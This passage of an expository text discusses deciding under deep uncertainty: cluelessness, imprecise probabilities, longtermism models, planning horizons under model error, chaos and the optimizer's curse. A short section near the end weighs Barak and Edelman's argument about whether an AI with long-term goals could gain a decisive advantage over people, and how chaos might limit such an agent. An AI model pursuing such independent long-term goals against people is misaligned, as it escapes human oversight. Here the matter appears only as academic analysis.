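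He can't prove that a rational agent's probabilities must be spread so widely, and appeals instead to the intuition that our evidence is extremely weak. He says he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a convincing theory of choice that supports them without playing down our ignorance.

The maximality rule also has problems. Mogensen discusses one, a puzzle by Adam Elga, which can be illustrated with bets on the weather. Someone will offer an agent two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if it stays dry tomorrow and loses $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the probability of rain could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50 and the second between −$7.50 and $10. The rule therefore allows the agent to refuse each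 bet and so miss a certain gain.

The agent can avoid this by comparing whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both by $5, whatever the probability of rain, even though neither bet alone is clearly worth taking. An agent that plans this way must be willing to take the second bet because it took the first.

Another difficulty arises with three options. Suppose A has an expected utility of 8 on one reasonable probability and −3 on another, a family-planning charity has −5 and 6, and the wish charity has 0 on both. Neither rival beats the wish charity on both probabilities, so the maximality rule permits it, even though it is not the best choice on any reasonable probability. A stricter rule permits only acts that are best on at least one probability in the set, so it excludes the wish charity. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, as in the donor's original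 choice.

Greaves considers how such rules might explain the discomfort of being clueless. If every option is permitted, the agent should feel as free as someone choosing between two identical apples. She finds it more promising to say that there is no definite fact about which options are permitted, yet the agent must still choose one.

### One probability, lightly held

A precise Bayesian, an agent that always assigns a single probability to each possibility, does not face these difficulties. If the donor puts q at 0.5, she should choose A, and if she puts it at 0.4, she should choose B. The two options are equal only at exactly 0.45. One objection is that she has no good reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4.

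Gregory Lewis proposes that clueless agents should still use single probabilities but recognise that these are fragile, meaning that further evidence or thought could easily change them. Suppose the donor puts q at 0.575 and thinks a month of research is equally likely to lower it to 0.3 or raise it to 0.85. Without the research, she should choose A, which has an expected advantage of 2.5. With the research, she would choose A only if q rose, gaining an advantage of 8 in that case and 0 otherwise, for an expected advantage of (8 + 0)/2 = 4. The research is therefore worth 1.5 units to her.

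On this proposal, cluelessness is often a reason to investigate, but the options are still ranked. If no useful research is possible, the donor should choose A, just as she would if her estimate were firm. People who favour imprecise probabilities will find this too confident, because her choice depends on an estimate she could easily have put lower.

### When influence fades

Even precise probabilities may give an agent little reason to act for the sake of the distant future. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on how our acts might affect the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predict our influence on it declines.

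Tarsney distinguishes two objections to longtermism: that nothing we could do would make a large and lasting difference, and that some of our possible acts would, but we can't tell which. He finds the second more plausible, because an ordinary person who knew the chances of every result of every act could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders and include enough scientific discoveries to make them follow it. So if we cannot improve the far future, it is because we lack that knowledge.

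His model compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that yields 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney takes as his unit of value. The other is research on pandemics that slightly raises the chance that civilisation will survive the next thousand years. Later events may then cancel the difference. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, or a new civilisation might arise where the old one had died out. If such events occur at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has occurred t years later is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the research is

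p × ∫ v(t) · e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, and v(t) is how much better it is, per year, for a civilisation to exist at time t than not to. The term e^(−rt) works like a discount factor. If r is 0.001, about 37 per cent of the expected difference remains after 1,000 years and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

To estimate p cautiously, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least 1 percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. The $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

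He considers two cases for v(t), a civilisation that stays on Earth and one that settles other stars. In the first case, suppose that 10 billion people live on Earth at any time and that each year one of them lives is worth one year of healthy life. Then v is 1 million units a year, and the research is worth about p × v/r, or 0.00000002/r. It is worth more than the health programme only if r is below one in 50 million a year.

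Space settlement makes the research more valuable. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so halving r makes the research worth roughly 16 times as much, compared with twice as much if everyone stays on Earth. This holds as long as most of the value arises within our own galaxy, where stars are relatively dense. Tarsney ends his calculation after 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out, but that limit hardly matters because most of the difference the research makes has faded long before then.

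The value of each settled star depends on who lives there. Tarsney puts it at 30,000 units a year if settlers live much as people do now, and at 10²⁰ if they use the star's energy to run simulated minds. On the higher figure, a single star is worth p × 10²⁰, or 2 million units, for each year the difference lasts. A one-in-a-million chance of just one such year would be worth 2 units, twice as much as the health programme.

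Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for agents who simply maximise expected value, especially once they allow for uncertainty about r and about space settlement. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, and it will not convince agents who refuse to act on such small probabilities.

The model also assumes that p is positive. If the evidence allowed values from −1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, perhaps because research on pathogens can also cause accidents, a larger future would increase both the possible harm and the possible benefit, so it would not help the agent rank its options.

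### Unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that this failure to rank is general. He set out the argument in a series of essays in 2025 and summarised it in 2026. It concerns impartial altruists, who want to do what is best for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. In outline:

1. An impartial altruist has reason to prefer one act to another only if she has reason to think that its total consequences are better.
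2. She hasn't conceived of many of the possible consequences, and she understands the rest only in broad categories, such as "humanity settles space".
3. A broad category covers both wonderful and terrible futures, so her evidence supports only a wide range of values for it.
4. When she compares any two acts, the range for the difference between them includes both positive and negative values.
5. So impartial altruism gives her no reason to prefer either act.

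Greaves's treatment of simple cluelessness doesn't obviously help with possibilities that nobody has thought of. It requires every story about one act to have an equally plausible counterpart about the other, and nobody can check whether these possibilities meet that condition.

The argument largely does not apply to goals that are limited in time and place. A council that wants to keep its streets dry cares about a few kinds of consequence, has seen similar ones before and will find out whether its flood wall works. An impartial altruist, by contrast, has never observed the total effect of any act on the future. The argument still has some force against limited goals, since van Dantzig apparently overlooked warming from emissions when he planned the Dutch dikes, but engineers could discover that omission and build the dikes higher.

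A common reply to DiGiovanni is that people who act on their best guesses do better than people who refuse to compare their options. He answers that the evidence for this comes from betting, markets and other activities with feedback, where people who guess badly lose and can learn from their losses.

### The learning trap

*The Learning Trap* (2026) tests that answer with simulated agents. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and its code. Dan Pandori, a software engineer, reproduced the results and entered the essay in a forum competition for critiques of cluelessness.

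In the main simulation, an agent makes 500 choices among ten projects and a safe option worth zero. Each project has a fixed value, which the agent doesn't know and which is as likely to be negative as positive. Choosing a project gives the agent a noisy reading of its value. The essay compares four agents over 300 runs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Draws a possible value for each project from its beliefs and takes the highest if it is above zero | about 661 |
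| Free picker | Has a range of estimates for each project and picks at random among options that no other clearly beats | about 670 |
| Defaulter | Has the same ranges but takes the safe option unless a project's worst estimate is above zero | 0 |
| Random | Picks any project at random | near 0 |

The difference between the first two agents could be due to chance. An agent that knew the best project from the start would average about 770, so both did well. The free picker began with eleven options that it could not rank, had fewer than two on average after 100 steps, and had one by the end. The defaulter never tried a project, so its estimates could not narrow from their initial range of −1.5 to +1.5.

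This last result was predictable without a simulation, since the defaulter avoids options whose effects it doesn't know. The free picker's success is more informative, because it shows that an agent can do well without reducing its beliefs to a single estimate. But the simulation favors experimentation, because a bad project does harm only while the agent keeps choosing it, so the free picker can't make an irreversible mistake.

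The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about single decisions without feedback. In its second simulation, an agent chooses once between two acts, one exactly as good as the other is bad, and its best guess about which is better is unrelated to the truth. Over 200,000 trials, agents that followed their best guess gained 0.001 on average, the same as agents that tossed a coin and within the margin of error of zero.

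This concession may be too generous to DiGiovanni, because it assumes that the guess contains no information. If the guess had a correlation of 0.1 with the truth, following it would gain about 0.08 per decision on the same scale. The dispute is partly about whether best guesses about the far future are even that good.

The third model, which needs only algebra, compares policies instead of single acts. An agent can stay in a familiar field and earn 1 unit per step, or enter an unfamiliar one to see what it is like. With probability p, the new field is worth 2 units per step. Otherwise, entering it costs 50 units plus the 1 unit that the agent would have earned at home, and the agent then goes back. Over T steps, exploring is better when

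p × T > (1 − p) × 51

The probability needed to justify exploring falls as the agent's time horizon grows.

| Number of steps, T | Lowest p that justifies exploring |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

Suppose the agent can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 steps ahead, exploring is better at every value of p in that range, so the maximality rule requires the agent to explore. As in Elga's puzzle, an agent can sometimes rank whole plans even when it cannot rank single acts.

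The most basic of the three objections in DiGiovanni's reply is that he never recommended doing nothing. Inaction also has unknown consequences, so impartial altruism gives no more reason for it than for anything else. The defaulter's failure therefore doesn't count against his view.

He also distinguishes becoming aware of some new considerations from becoming aware of all those that determine whether an act does more good than harm. In the third model, exploration reveals all of these at once. In reality, an altruist might learn a great deal and still not know whether her work was beneficial overall.

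His remaining objection is that nobody knows T. If p is 0.15, exploring has an expected gain of about 32 units over 500 steps but an expected loss of about 36 units over 50 steps. An agent that cannot narrow down how much time it will have to benefit from what it learns may again be unable to rank the two policies.

Pandori replied that the disagreement was mainly factual, about how much we can learn and whether success with shorter forecasts carries over to the very long run. He thinks it does, and asked DiGiovanni what evidence could persuade him that we can foresee distant consequences. Another commenter pointed out that useful feedback about the far future might take a thousand years or more to arrive, during which many other events would obscure the effect of any one act.

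### Choosing without a ranking

An agent that can't rank its options still has to act, and under the maximality rule it may choose any of them. According to Greaves, many people react to cluelessness by giving less to charity, or nothing, but if the options really are unranked, keeping the money is no better supported than giving it away. DiGiovanni stresses that the agent still has reasons unrelated to the total good, and it can use these to choose instead of picking at random. They could include a promise, loyalty to a friend or concern for one's own town.

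An agent can also follow a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the relevant information. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argue that this can be a rational way for clueless agents to decide. They distinguish between whether an act is the best one and whether the agent decided sensibly. If deliberating about the distant future takes time and rarely improves the choice, it may be sensible to follow a rule such as "support the programme with the best measured results", even though nobody can show that it picks the best act. Burch-Brown defends rules in a related way in *Clues for Consequentialists*, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't predict the consequences of each act.

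Jesse Clifton and others have proposed a more radical approach called bracketing, in which the agent sets aside the effects it is clueless about and decides based on the rest. The donor would ignore the long-run effects and choose A for its direct advantage of 1 unit. Most people would also choose A, but bracketing requires her to ignore effects that she believes are probably much larger than the ones she counts.

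She also has to decide how to group the distant consequences. Suppose A will make one future generation much better off and another much worse off. She cannot tell which is which, but she knows the combined effect will be a loss of 3 units. If she considers the generations separately, she is clueless about each, sets both aside and chooses A for its direct advantage of 1 unit. If she considers them together, A is worse than B by 2 units, so she should choose B.

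## How far ahead should a planner look when its model is imperfect?

A planning agent usually predicts the future one step at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. An error in its model or in its knowledge of the present therefore affects every later prediction, so an agent that cares about the distant future can sometimes do better by planning over a shorter horizon, even if it has unlimited time to calculate.

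### How prediction errors grow

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts considers a ball bouncing between round bumpers. If the ball starts slightly to one side of where the player thinks it is, it hits the curved bumper at a slightly different angle than expected, and it strays further from its predicted path as it travels to the next bumper. The error grows about fivefold with each bounce.

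Scientists call a system chaotic if small errors grow exponentially in this way. If the growth rate is L, an initial error e becomes e × exp(L·t) after t steps. It reaches size D after

t = ln(D/e) / L

steps. In pinball, L is ln 5, or about 1.6. Suppose a prediction becomes useless once the error is as wide as a bumper, say 2.5 centimetres.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.5 cm |
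|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom | 12 |

Measuring the ball a million times more precisely, to a nanometre instead of a millimetre, buys fewer than nine more bounces.

Errors grow more slowly in other systems. In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) studies how long the predictions of learned models stay reliable, and distinguishes quantities in which old errors grow, persist or shrink. If a model adds an error of 0.01 at every step, the total error depends heavily on what happens to the earlier errors.

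| Steps ahead | Old errors grow by half each step | Old errors persist | Old errors halve each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 66 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The same system can contain quantities of all these kinds. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after twenty bounces, but anyone can predict that it will eventually roll down towards the flippers. Wang similarly explains that astronomers can forecast eclipses for millennia, while weather forecasts fail after about two weeks, because the motion of the planets conserves certain quantities exactly and errors in those quantities do not grow. How far ahead a planner can usefully look therefore depends on what it needs to predict.

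### Why looking further can lead to worse choices

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. Going left earns 1 unit of reward at once, and going right earns nothing. Either way, the robot then enters one of two rooms and stays there permanently. One room gives 1 unit of reward at every later step, and the other gives none. Both routes are equally likely to lead to the rewarding room, so the robot should go left. But it doesn't know these probabilities, so it estimates them from the results of trying each route twice.

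With a discount factor of γ, the paying room is worth γ + γ² + …, or γ/(1 − γ). If the right-hand route seems more likely to lead there by an amount d, the robot will go right when

d × γ/(1 − γ) > 1

With γ at 0.4, the reward room is worth only two-thirds of a unit, so the robot always goes left, however misleading its experience has been. With γ at 0.9, the room is worth 9 units, and the robot goes right whenever that route did better in the trials, which happens by chance 31 per cent of the time. The longer horizon magnifies a small error in the estimated probabilities enough to outweigh a reward that the robot is certain to get.

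More experience reduces the problem, but a robot with a longer horizon needs much more of it. With γ at 0.9, the robot makes this mistake only about 5 per cent of the time once it has tried each route 100 times. With γ at 0.99, it needs about 13,000 tries of each route to do as well. If the right-hand route were much better, though, the robot with the short horizon would miss the benefit.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out a general form of this trade-off. Their planner estimates how the world changes from n observations of each act in each state, and then acts as though the estimates were true. (This is certainty equivalence, but without the conditions that made it the best policy for the central bank.) The planner uses an effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), while the problem itself has a longer one, H′, which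 determines how well the planner has really done. If R is the largest reward available at any step, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planner loses no more than

(H′ − H)·R + 2·H²·R·√( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / (2n) )

compared with the best possible policy. S is the number of states, A is the number of acts, and N is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal at horizon H.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as H approaches H′. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It rises with the horizon and shrinks with more data, so the best horizon lengthens as data increases.

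The table below gives the bound for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, a true horizon of 100 steps and a largest reward of 1. Here δ is 0.05 and N is 1,024, a cautious value that counts every possible policy.

| Observations of each act in each state | Planning 10 steps ahead | Planning 30 steps ahead | Planning 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95 | 117 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 85 | 165 |
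| 1,000,000 | 91 | 75 | 52 |

Of these three horizons, the one with the lowest bound on loss is 10 steps in the first row, 30 in the second and 100 in the third. With a hundred times as much data, the planner can look ten times as far. But no policy can lose more than 100 in this problem, so even the best guarantee in the first row is nearly worthless. The bound is more useful for deciding whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon than for estimating the loss.

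A long horizon leads to overfitting, which means choosing a policy because it suits accidents in the data. This happens because lengthening the horizon increases N, the number of policies that are optimal under at least one possible model. If a planner counts only immediate reward, and each state has a single act with the highest reward, N is 1. Jiang and colleagues prove that N never falls as the horizon grows, because a policy that is best over a short horizon is also best over a longer one in a world that changes more slowly. If the highest reward isn't available in every state, N eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 policies in the example. With so many candidates, a poor policy is more likely to look best by accident.

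They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The planner learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of ten random actions each, and they repeated this with 1,000 different datasets for each problem and amount of data. They compared discount factors for planning from 0 to 0.99. The best factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100. Such horizons would probably be too short for many real problems, because each action in these random problems could lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice must have faded quickly.

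A planner with an accurate model can have the same difficulty if it lacks the time to search thoroughly. In a standard test problem with too many states for exact planning, Jiang and colleagues let a planner sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each action. With each number of samples, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the planner took more samples.

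A designer can't use the formula to choose a horizon, because the true model is unknown. One practical method is to hold back part of the data, plan with the rest at several horizons, and keep the horizon whose policy does best in a model built from the held-back data. On 10,000 random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method can favour short-sighted policies when little data is held back.

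### How much the agent can change

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, consider this bound loose because it ignores the structure of the problem, including how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. They measure this effect by action variation, the most that the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state.

If the action variation is zero, an agent that counts only immediate reward loses nothing, however long the true horizon is. Its acts don't affect later states, so those states are background uncertainty and make no difference to which act is best. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommendation system whose current suggestions don't affect the results of later ones. Its designers can safely treat each recommendation as a separate problem.

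Even a small influence at each step can add up. Suppose the true horizon is 100 steps and an agent with a perfect model plans only 10 steps ahead. Lefebvre and Durand build on an earlier bound that limits how much the agent can lose by being short-sighted. If no action can change the probability of any event at the next step by more than 1 percentage point, this limit is still half as high as it would be if actions completely determined the next state.

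Even with a perfect model, looking further ahead eventually stops helping. In any problem with a finite number of states and actions, the best policy stops changing once the discount factor is high enough. Lefebvre and Durand's analysis also suggests that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can see only part of its state. Such an agent has to average over the states that fit its observations, so the situations it can tell apart tend to differ less in value, and it loses less by not planning which of them to reach.

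### When predictions spread out

If a planner's model represents uncertainty properly, distant outcomes can stop affecting its choice even without discounting, so its designer doesn't always need to choose a shorter horizon.

A machine that works either well or badly might have a 10 per cent chance each week of switching between the two. An overhaul would make it work well this week, and without one it will work badly. After t weeks, the probability that it is working well is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^t with the overhaul and 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8^t without it. The difference is 0.8^t, which is 33 percentage points after 5 weeks, 11 after 10 and 1 after 20. The benefit of the overhaul therefore shrinks as if the owner discounted the future by a factor of 0.8 per week, and about 99 per cent of it comes in the first 20 weeks even if the owner cares equally about every week.

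*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes an early robot planner that benefited from this effect. Its model consisted of five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the robot's experience. Each network's probability distribution for the next state represented aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks represented epistemic uncertainty. To evaluate a sequence of actions, the planner simulated 20 possible futures and averaged their rewards.

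The simulated futures drifted further apart with each step, so the average reward from distant steps depended less and less on the action chosen. In the words of Chua and colleagues, the planner then "effectively ignores the unpredictable". In their tests on half-cheetah, a simulated running task, planners that followed a single predicted future did badly when the horizon was too long, because errors built up and nothing in the prediction revealed them. Planners that simulated a spread of futures were much less affected by long horizons.

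This works only if the model is uncertain where it should be. An overconfident model can predict large differences between the distant outcomes of acts that are really equivalent, and a planner that searches through many acts is likely to find the ones its model overrates.

As a probabilistic model's predictions spread out over time, they lose only the effects that really do fade. If a machine could break beyond repair, an action that made this more likely would still affect the predictions, however many weeks ahead they went. A good probabilistic planner can therefore ignore ordinary wear a year from now and still avoid permanent damage.

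### Planning again at every step

The planner built by Chua and colleagues chooses a sequence of actions but carries out only the first, then observes the new state and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Each observation replaces a prediction, so errors accumulate over one plan instead of over the whole task. The planner can therefore work through a long task using short plans, just as a driver in fog can cross a country while never seeing more than 50 metres of road.

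A planner that simulates only a few steps can still account for later rewards. The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) chooses actions by trying out many sequences in a model whose structure borrows from the physics of energy and momentum. It simulates 6 steps, then adds a learned estimate of the value of the state it has reached. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate covers rewards far beyond the sixth step.

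Increasing the number of simulated steps beyond a range of 6 to 14 reduced the planner's reward on three of four simulated control tasks and made each decision take 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The model's prediction errors may explain the lower reward. The following table compares them with those of TD-MPC2, an earlier planner that also uses a learned model.

| Task | *HaM-World*, 3 steps ahead | *HaM-World*, 20 steps ahead | TD-MPC2, 3 steps ahead | TD-MPC2, 20 steps ahead |
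|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning an object with a finger | 0.72 | 11.55 | 3.48 | 3.90 |
| Reaching for a target | 1.28 | 14.05 | 3.34 | 3.68 |
| Running | 1.21 | 9.45 | 4.28 | 4.91 |

On all four tasks, *HaM-World* had much smaller prediction errors than TD-MPC2 at 3 steps but larger errors at 20 steps. It still earned more reward on every task. This would make sense if a planner that keeps replanning depends most on accuracy over the next few steps. But other differences between the two systems could also explain the result, and the error comparison is rough because each model's errors are measured in its own internal coordinates. The evidence also comes from only three training runs per task.

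METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for them, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. This is different from how far ahead the model plans.

### When to look again

Replanning at every step assumes that the agent can observe the world whenever it likes. If observations take a lot of time or resources, it has to decide how long to rely on its predictions before checking them. The formula t = ln(D/e)/L gives an answer, provided the agent knows how fast its errors grow.

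Wang tested how much knowing this matters, using a simulated chaotic system with 40 variables arranged in a ring. An agent had to keep its forecast within a permitted error with a limited number of observations. It used the same forecasting model throughout, but timed its observations with one of two estimates of the growth rate. The estimate from a model with the ring's symmetry built in was accurate, while the one from an ordinary neural network was about three times too high.

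The agent with the inflated estimate used up its observations by checking its forecast too often at first. In the median run, its forecast exceeded the error limit 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the agent with the accurate estimate. The accurate estimate did better in all 20 runs. Wang also proves that overestimating the growth rate by some factor multiplies the number of observations an agent needs by the same factor. Too much doubt about a model can therefore also waste observations and increase forecast errors.

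The symmetrical model's advantage was limited. Correcting the ordinary network's estimate with extra data could largely close the gap. In a second system, a ring of pendulums, the accurate estimate did better in two of three runs. Knowing the reliable horizon helped the agent decide when to look, but it did not improve short-range control. These are small experiments by a single author, and the forecasts concern systems with a neat symmetry that most real problems lack.

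### How much of a plan to work out in advance

Planning too far ahead can also waste effort, because events may make the later parts of a plan obsolete. Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for how far ahead to plan in *Eureka*, a report on how AI agents can organise long research projects. The next stage of such a project often depends on results nobody has yet.

Suppose it costs c to plan a step, whether the agent does it now or later. Let p be the probability that the step will still make sense when the agent reaches it. If it does, having planned it early brings a benefit b, for example because other work can start sooner. Planning now costs c for certain. With probability p, it saves the later cost c and brings the benefit b, so the expected gain is

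p(c + b) − c

The agent should plan a step now if the probability p that the step will stay valid is at least c/(c + b), where c is the cost and b is the benefit. When the cost and the benefit are equal, p must be at least one half.

If each further step into the future leaves a plan with a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the sixth step has a 53 per cent chance of staying valid and the seventh a 48 per cent chance. The agent should then plan six steps ahead. At 80 per cent per step, the third has a 51 per cent chance and the fourth 41 per cent, so it should plan three. The answer changes with the benefit of planning early:

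| Benefit compared with cost | Lowest acceptable chance of staying valid | Steps to plan at 90% survival per step | Steps to plan at 80% survival per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 75% | 2 | 1 |
| Equal | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| Three times | 25% | 13 | 6 |

These figures assume that an obsolete plan is worthless. Wong and colleagues also model the case where the agent can reuse part of it. If the agent can recover half the effort, and the effort and benefit are equal, the lowest acceptable chance falls to one in three. The agent should then plan ten steps ahead at 90 per cent survival and four at 80 per cent.

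The rule also assumes that the agent can decide about each step separately, which is often false. A mountaineer need not work out every foothold of the descent before setting off, since the weather may change the route, but she shouldn't go up unless she knows there is some way down. The rule guides when an agent should work out the details of later steps, but it doesn't justify ignoring where the first step leads.

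### Does chaos limit what a very capable agent can achieve?

Heninger uses pinball to argue that some things are impossible for any intelligence, however great. Since nobody can locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, nobody can predict its path for more than about twelve bounces. If important parts of the world behave like pinball, getting better at prediction soon stops helping much.

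The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They think the real world is too chaotic for extra reasoning power to improve long-term planning much. In their view, AI systems will have their clearest advantage in short-term tasks, and people can use such systems as tools. An AI with long-term goals of its own would then have no decisive advantage over people using these tools.

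The mathematics of chaos gives some support to the idea that a planner with an imperfect model should limit how far ahead it looks. To double the number of steps it can predict in a chaotic system, an agent has to square the ratio between the error it can tolerate and its initial error. A pinball player who measures to a micrometre can predict about 6 bounces. To predict twice as many, she would have to measure 25,000 times more precisely.

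One reply is that a limit on forecasting does not necessarily limit an agent's ability to achieve its goals. People have always had to plan in a chaotic world, and some are still far better at it than others. An experienced general will usually defeat a beginner, though neither can foresee the course of the war. It is easy to predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a novice, even though nobody can predict the position after 30 moves. If unpredictable events made skill useless, adults would be hardly better than children at running a business.

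Barak and Edelman can accept this, because they claim only that the gains diminish. Skill could matter greatly up to the level of the best human strategists and much less beyond it. The pinball calculation can't settle whether it does, because it relies on a known growth rate for errors. Nobody has measured such a rate for wars or markets, or shown that success in them depends on the quantities in which errors grow fastest.

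Another reply is that a capable agent can often avoid chaos. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players try to keep the ball away from the bumpers and score most of their points with shots they can predict. A company can similarly sign a long contract instead of betting on next year's prices.

An agent can also stabilise a chaotic system by correcting it repeatedly. Suppose a system's distance from its target, x, grows fivefold at each step, like the error in pinball, but that the agent can add a push u:

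x′ = 5x + u

The agent measures x with an error of up to 0.01. If it only forecasts, its error could exceed 100 within six steps. But if it measures x at every step and pushes by −5 times the result, everything cancels except five times the latest measurement error, so the system stays within 0.05 of its target indefinitely. The agent doesn't need a forecast six steps ahead because it acts before the error has time to grow. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small, well-timed adjustments can hold real chaotic systems to a regular path in a similar way.

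Stabilising a system requires frequent observation and enough power. If the agent measured x only at every third step, the distance could reach 1.25 between measurements. If it could never push by more than 1, it would lose control once x exceeded 0.25, because x would then grow by more than the push could remove. Nobody has the means to stabilise the weather of a whole continent. People are also harder to steer than a pendulum, since they may notice the attempt and resist.

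Chaos increases an agent's influence, because a tiny push now can completely change where the ball is later, but after a few steps the agent can no longer predict what its push will do. An agent that can act again after every bounce can always predict some of its effect on the next one, and may be able to use this to reach a distant goal. Chaos is a much more serious limit for an agent that can act only once, long before the outcome.

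## What does a reward maximiser do when long-run reward is uncertain?

A plain reward maximiser takes whichever act has the highest expected reward, so it values a certain 6 units and an even chance of 0 or 12 equally. Being less sure of the future does not by itself make it more cautious. It holds back only if the uncertain possibilities lower an act's average reward, or if its designers have given it a different rule for choosing.

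### Three ways to treat an uncertain estimate

Suppose an agent can have 5 units of reward for certain, or try something it expects to bring 6, give or take 3. It could judge the uncertain act by its average, by the top of the range or by the bottom.

| Rule | Value it gives the uncertain act | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (average) | 6 | The uncertain act |
| Optimistic (top of the range) | 9 | The uncertain act |
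| Pessimistic (bottom of the range) | 3 | The sure 5 |

All three rules score an act by its average plus k times its spread, with k at 0 for the neutral agent, 1 for the optimist and −1 for the pessimist. An agent prefers the sure 5 only if it subtracts more than a third of the spread. If the spread grew from 3 to 300, the neutral agent would still take the uncertain act, but an agent that subtracted even a hundredth of the spread would take the sure 5.

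Optimism looks reckless, but it helps an agent that can try again. Suppose the uncertain act brings either 1.5 or 7.5 every time, with equal probability, and the agent will face the same choice ten times. The average is 4.5, so a neutral agent that considers one round at a time always takes the sure 5 and ends with 50. An optimist gives the act a value of 7.5 and tries it. It then knows the true reward, and either keeps choosing the act or goes back to the sure 5. Its expected total is

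4.5 + 9 × (7.5 + 5)/2 = 60.75

A neutral agent that planned all ten rounds together would also try the act, because it would count the benefit of learning. That calculation is very hard in large problems, and optimism is a substitute that takes much less computation. Optimism is safe only if the agent can survive its mistakes, but it does help the agent correct them, because an optimist tries the acts it overrates and finds out that they are worse than it thought. A pessimist, like the defaulter in *The Learning Trap*, never tries the acts it underrates, so it doesn't find out that they are better than it thought.

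### The optimizer's curse

Some agents must learn from a fixed set of records and cannot test their ideas. For example, a hospital might train a program on old patient records to recommend treatments. If the program overrates a treatment that few patients received, nothing in the records will correct it. Choosing the option with the highest estimated value makes this kind of mistake likely, a problem that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006.

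Suppose every new treatment is really worth 4, and the program's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will usually belong to a treatment whose error was large and positive.

| Number of treatments compared | Average of the highest estimate | True value of the chosen treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 4 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 4 |
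| 1,000 | 13.7 | 4 |

If these were the only treatments, the result would fall short of the program's estimate, but the choice would do no harm because they are all equally good. The harm comes when the program compares them with a treatment whose value is well established. If the standard treatment is reliably worth 5, a program that compares it with 100 new ones will almost always choose a new one worth 4. The same curse affects a planner that searches through many acts with an imperfect model.

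Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose past experience shows that new treatments are typically worth 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the true values is then 1 and the variance of the errors is 9, so the program should believe only a tenth of any difference from 4:

4 + 1/(1 + 9) × (11.5 − 4) = 4.75

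This is below 5, so the program should recommend the standard treatment. If a neutral agent knows how unreliable its estimates are, it therefore avoids the curse without any special caution. Between a sure 5 and an estimate of 6, the neutral rule may be a mistake unless the 6 already includes this correction.

Pessimism is a cruder remedy that doesn't require knowing what new treatments are usually worth. The program subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is largest for the most uncertain estimates, which tend to be those for treatments with few records. The penalty has to be large if there are many options. With 100 new treatments, subtracting one standard deviation hardly helps, because the highest estimate is still 8.5. Subtracting three makes the program keep the standard treatment about 96 per cent of the time. However, the program will also reject a better new treatment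 if the records contain too few cases to show that it is better.

### An agent that assumes the worst

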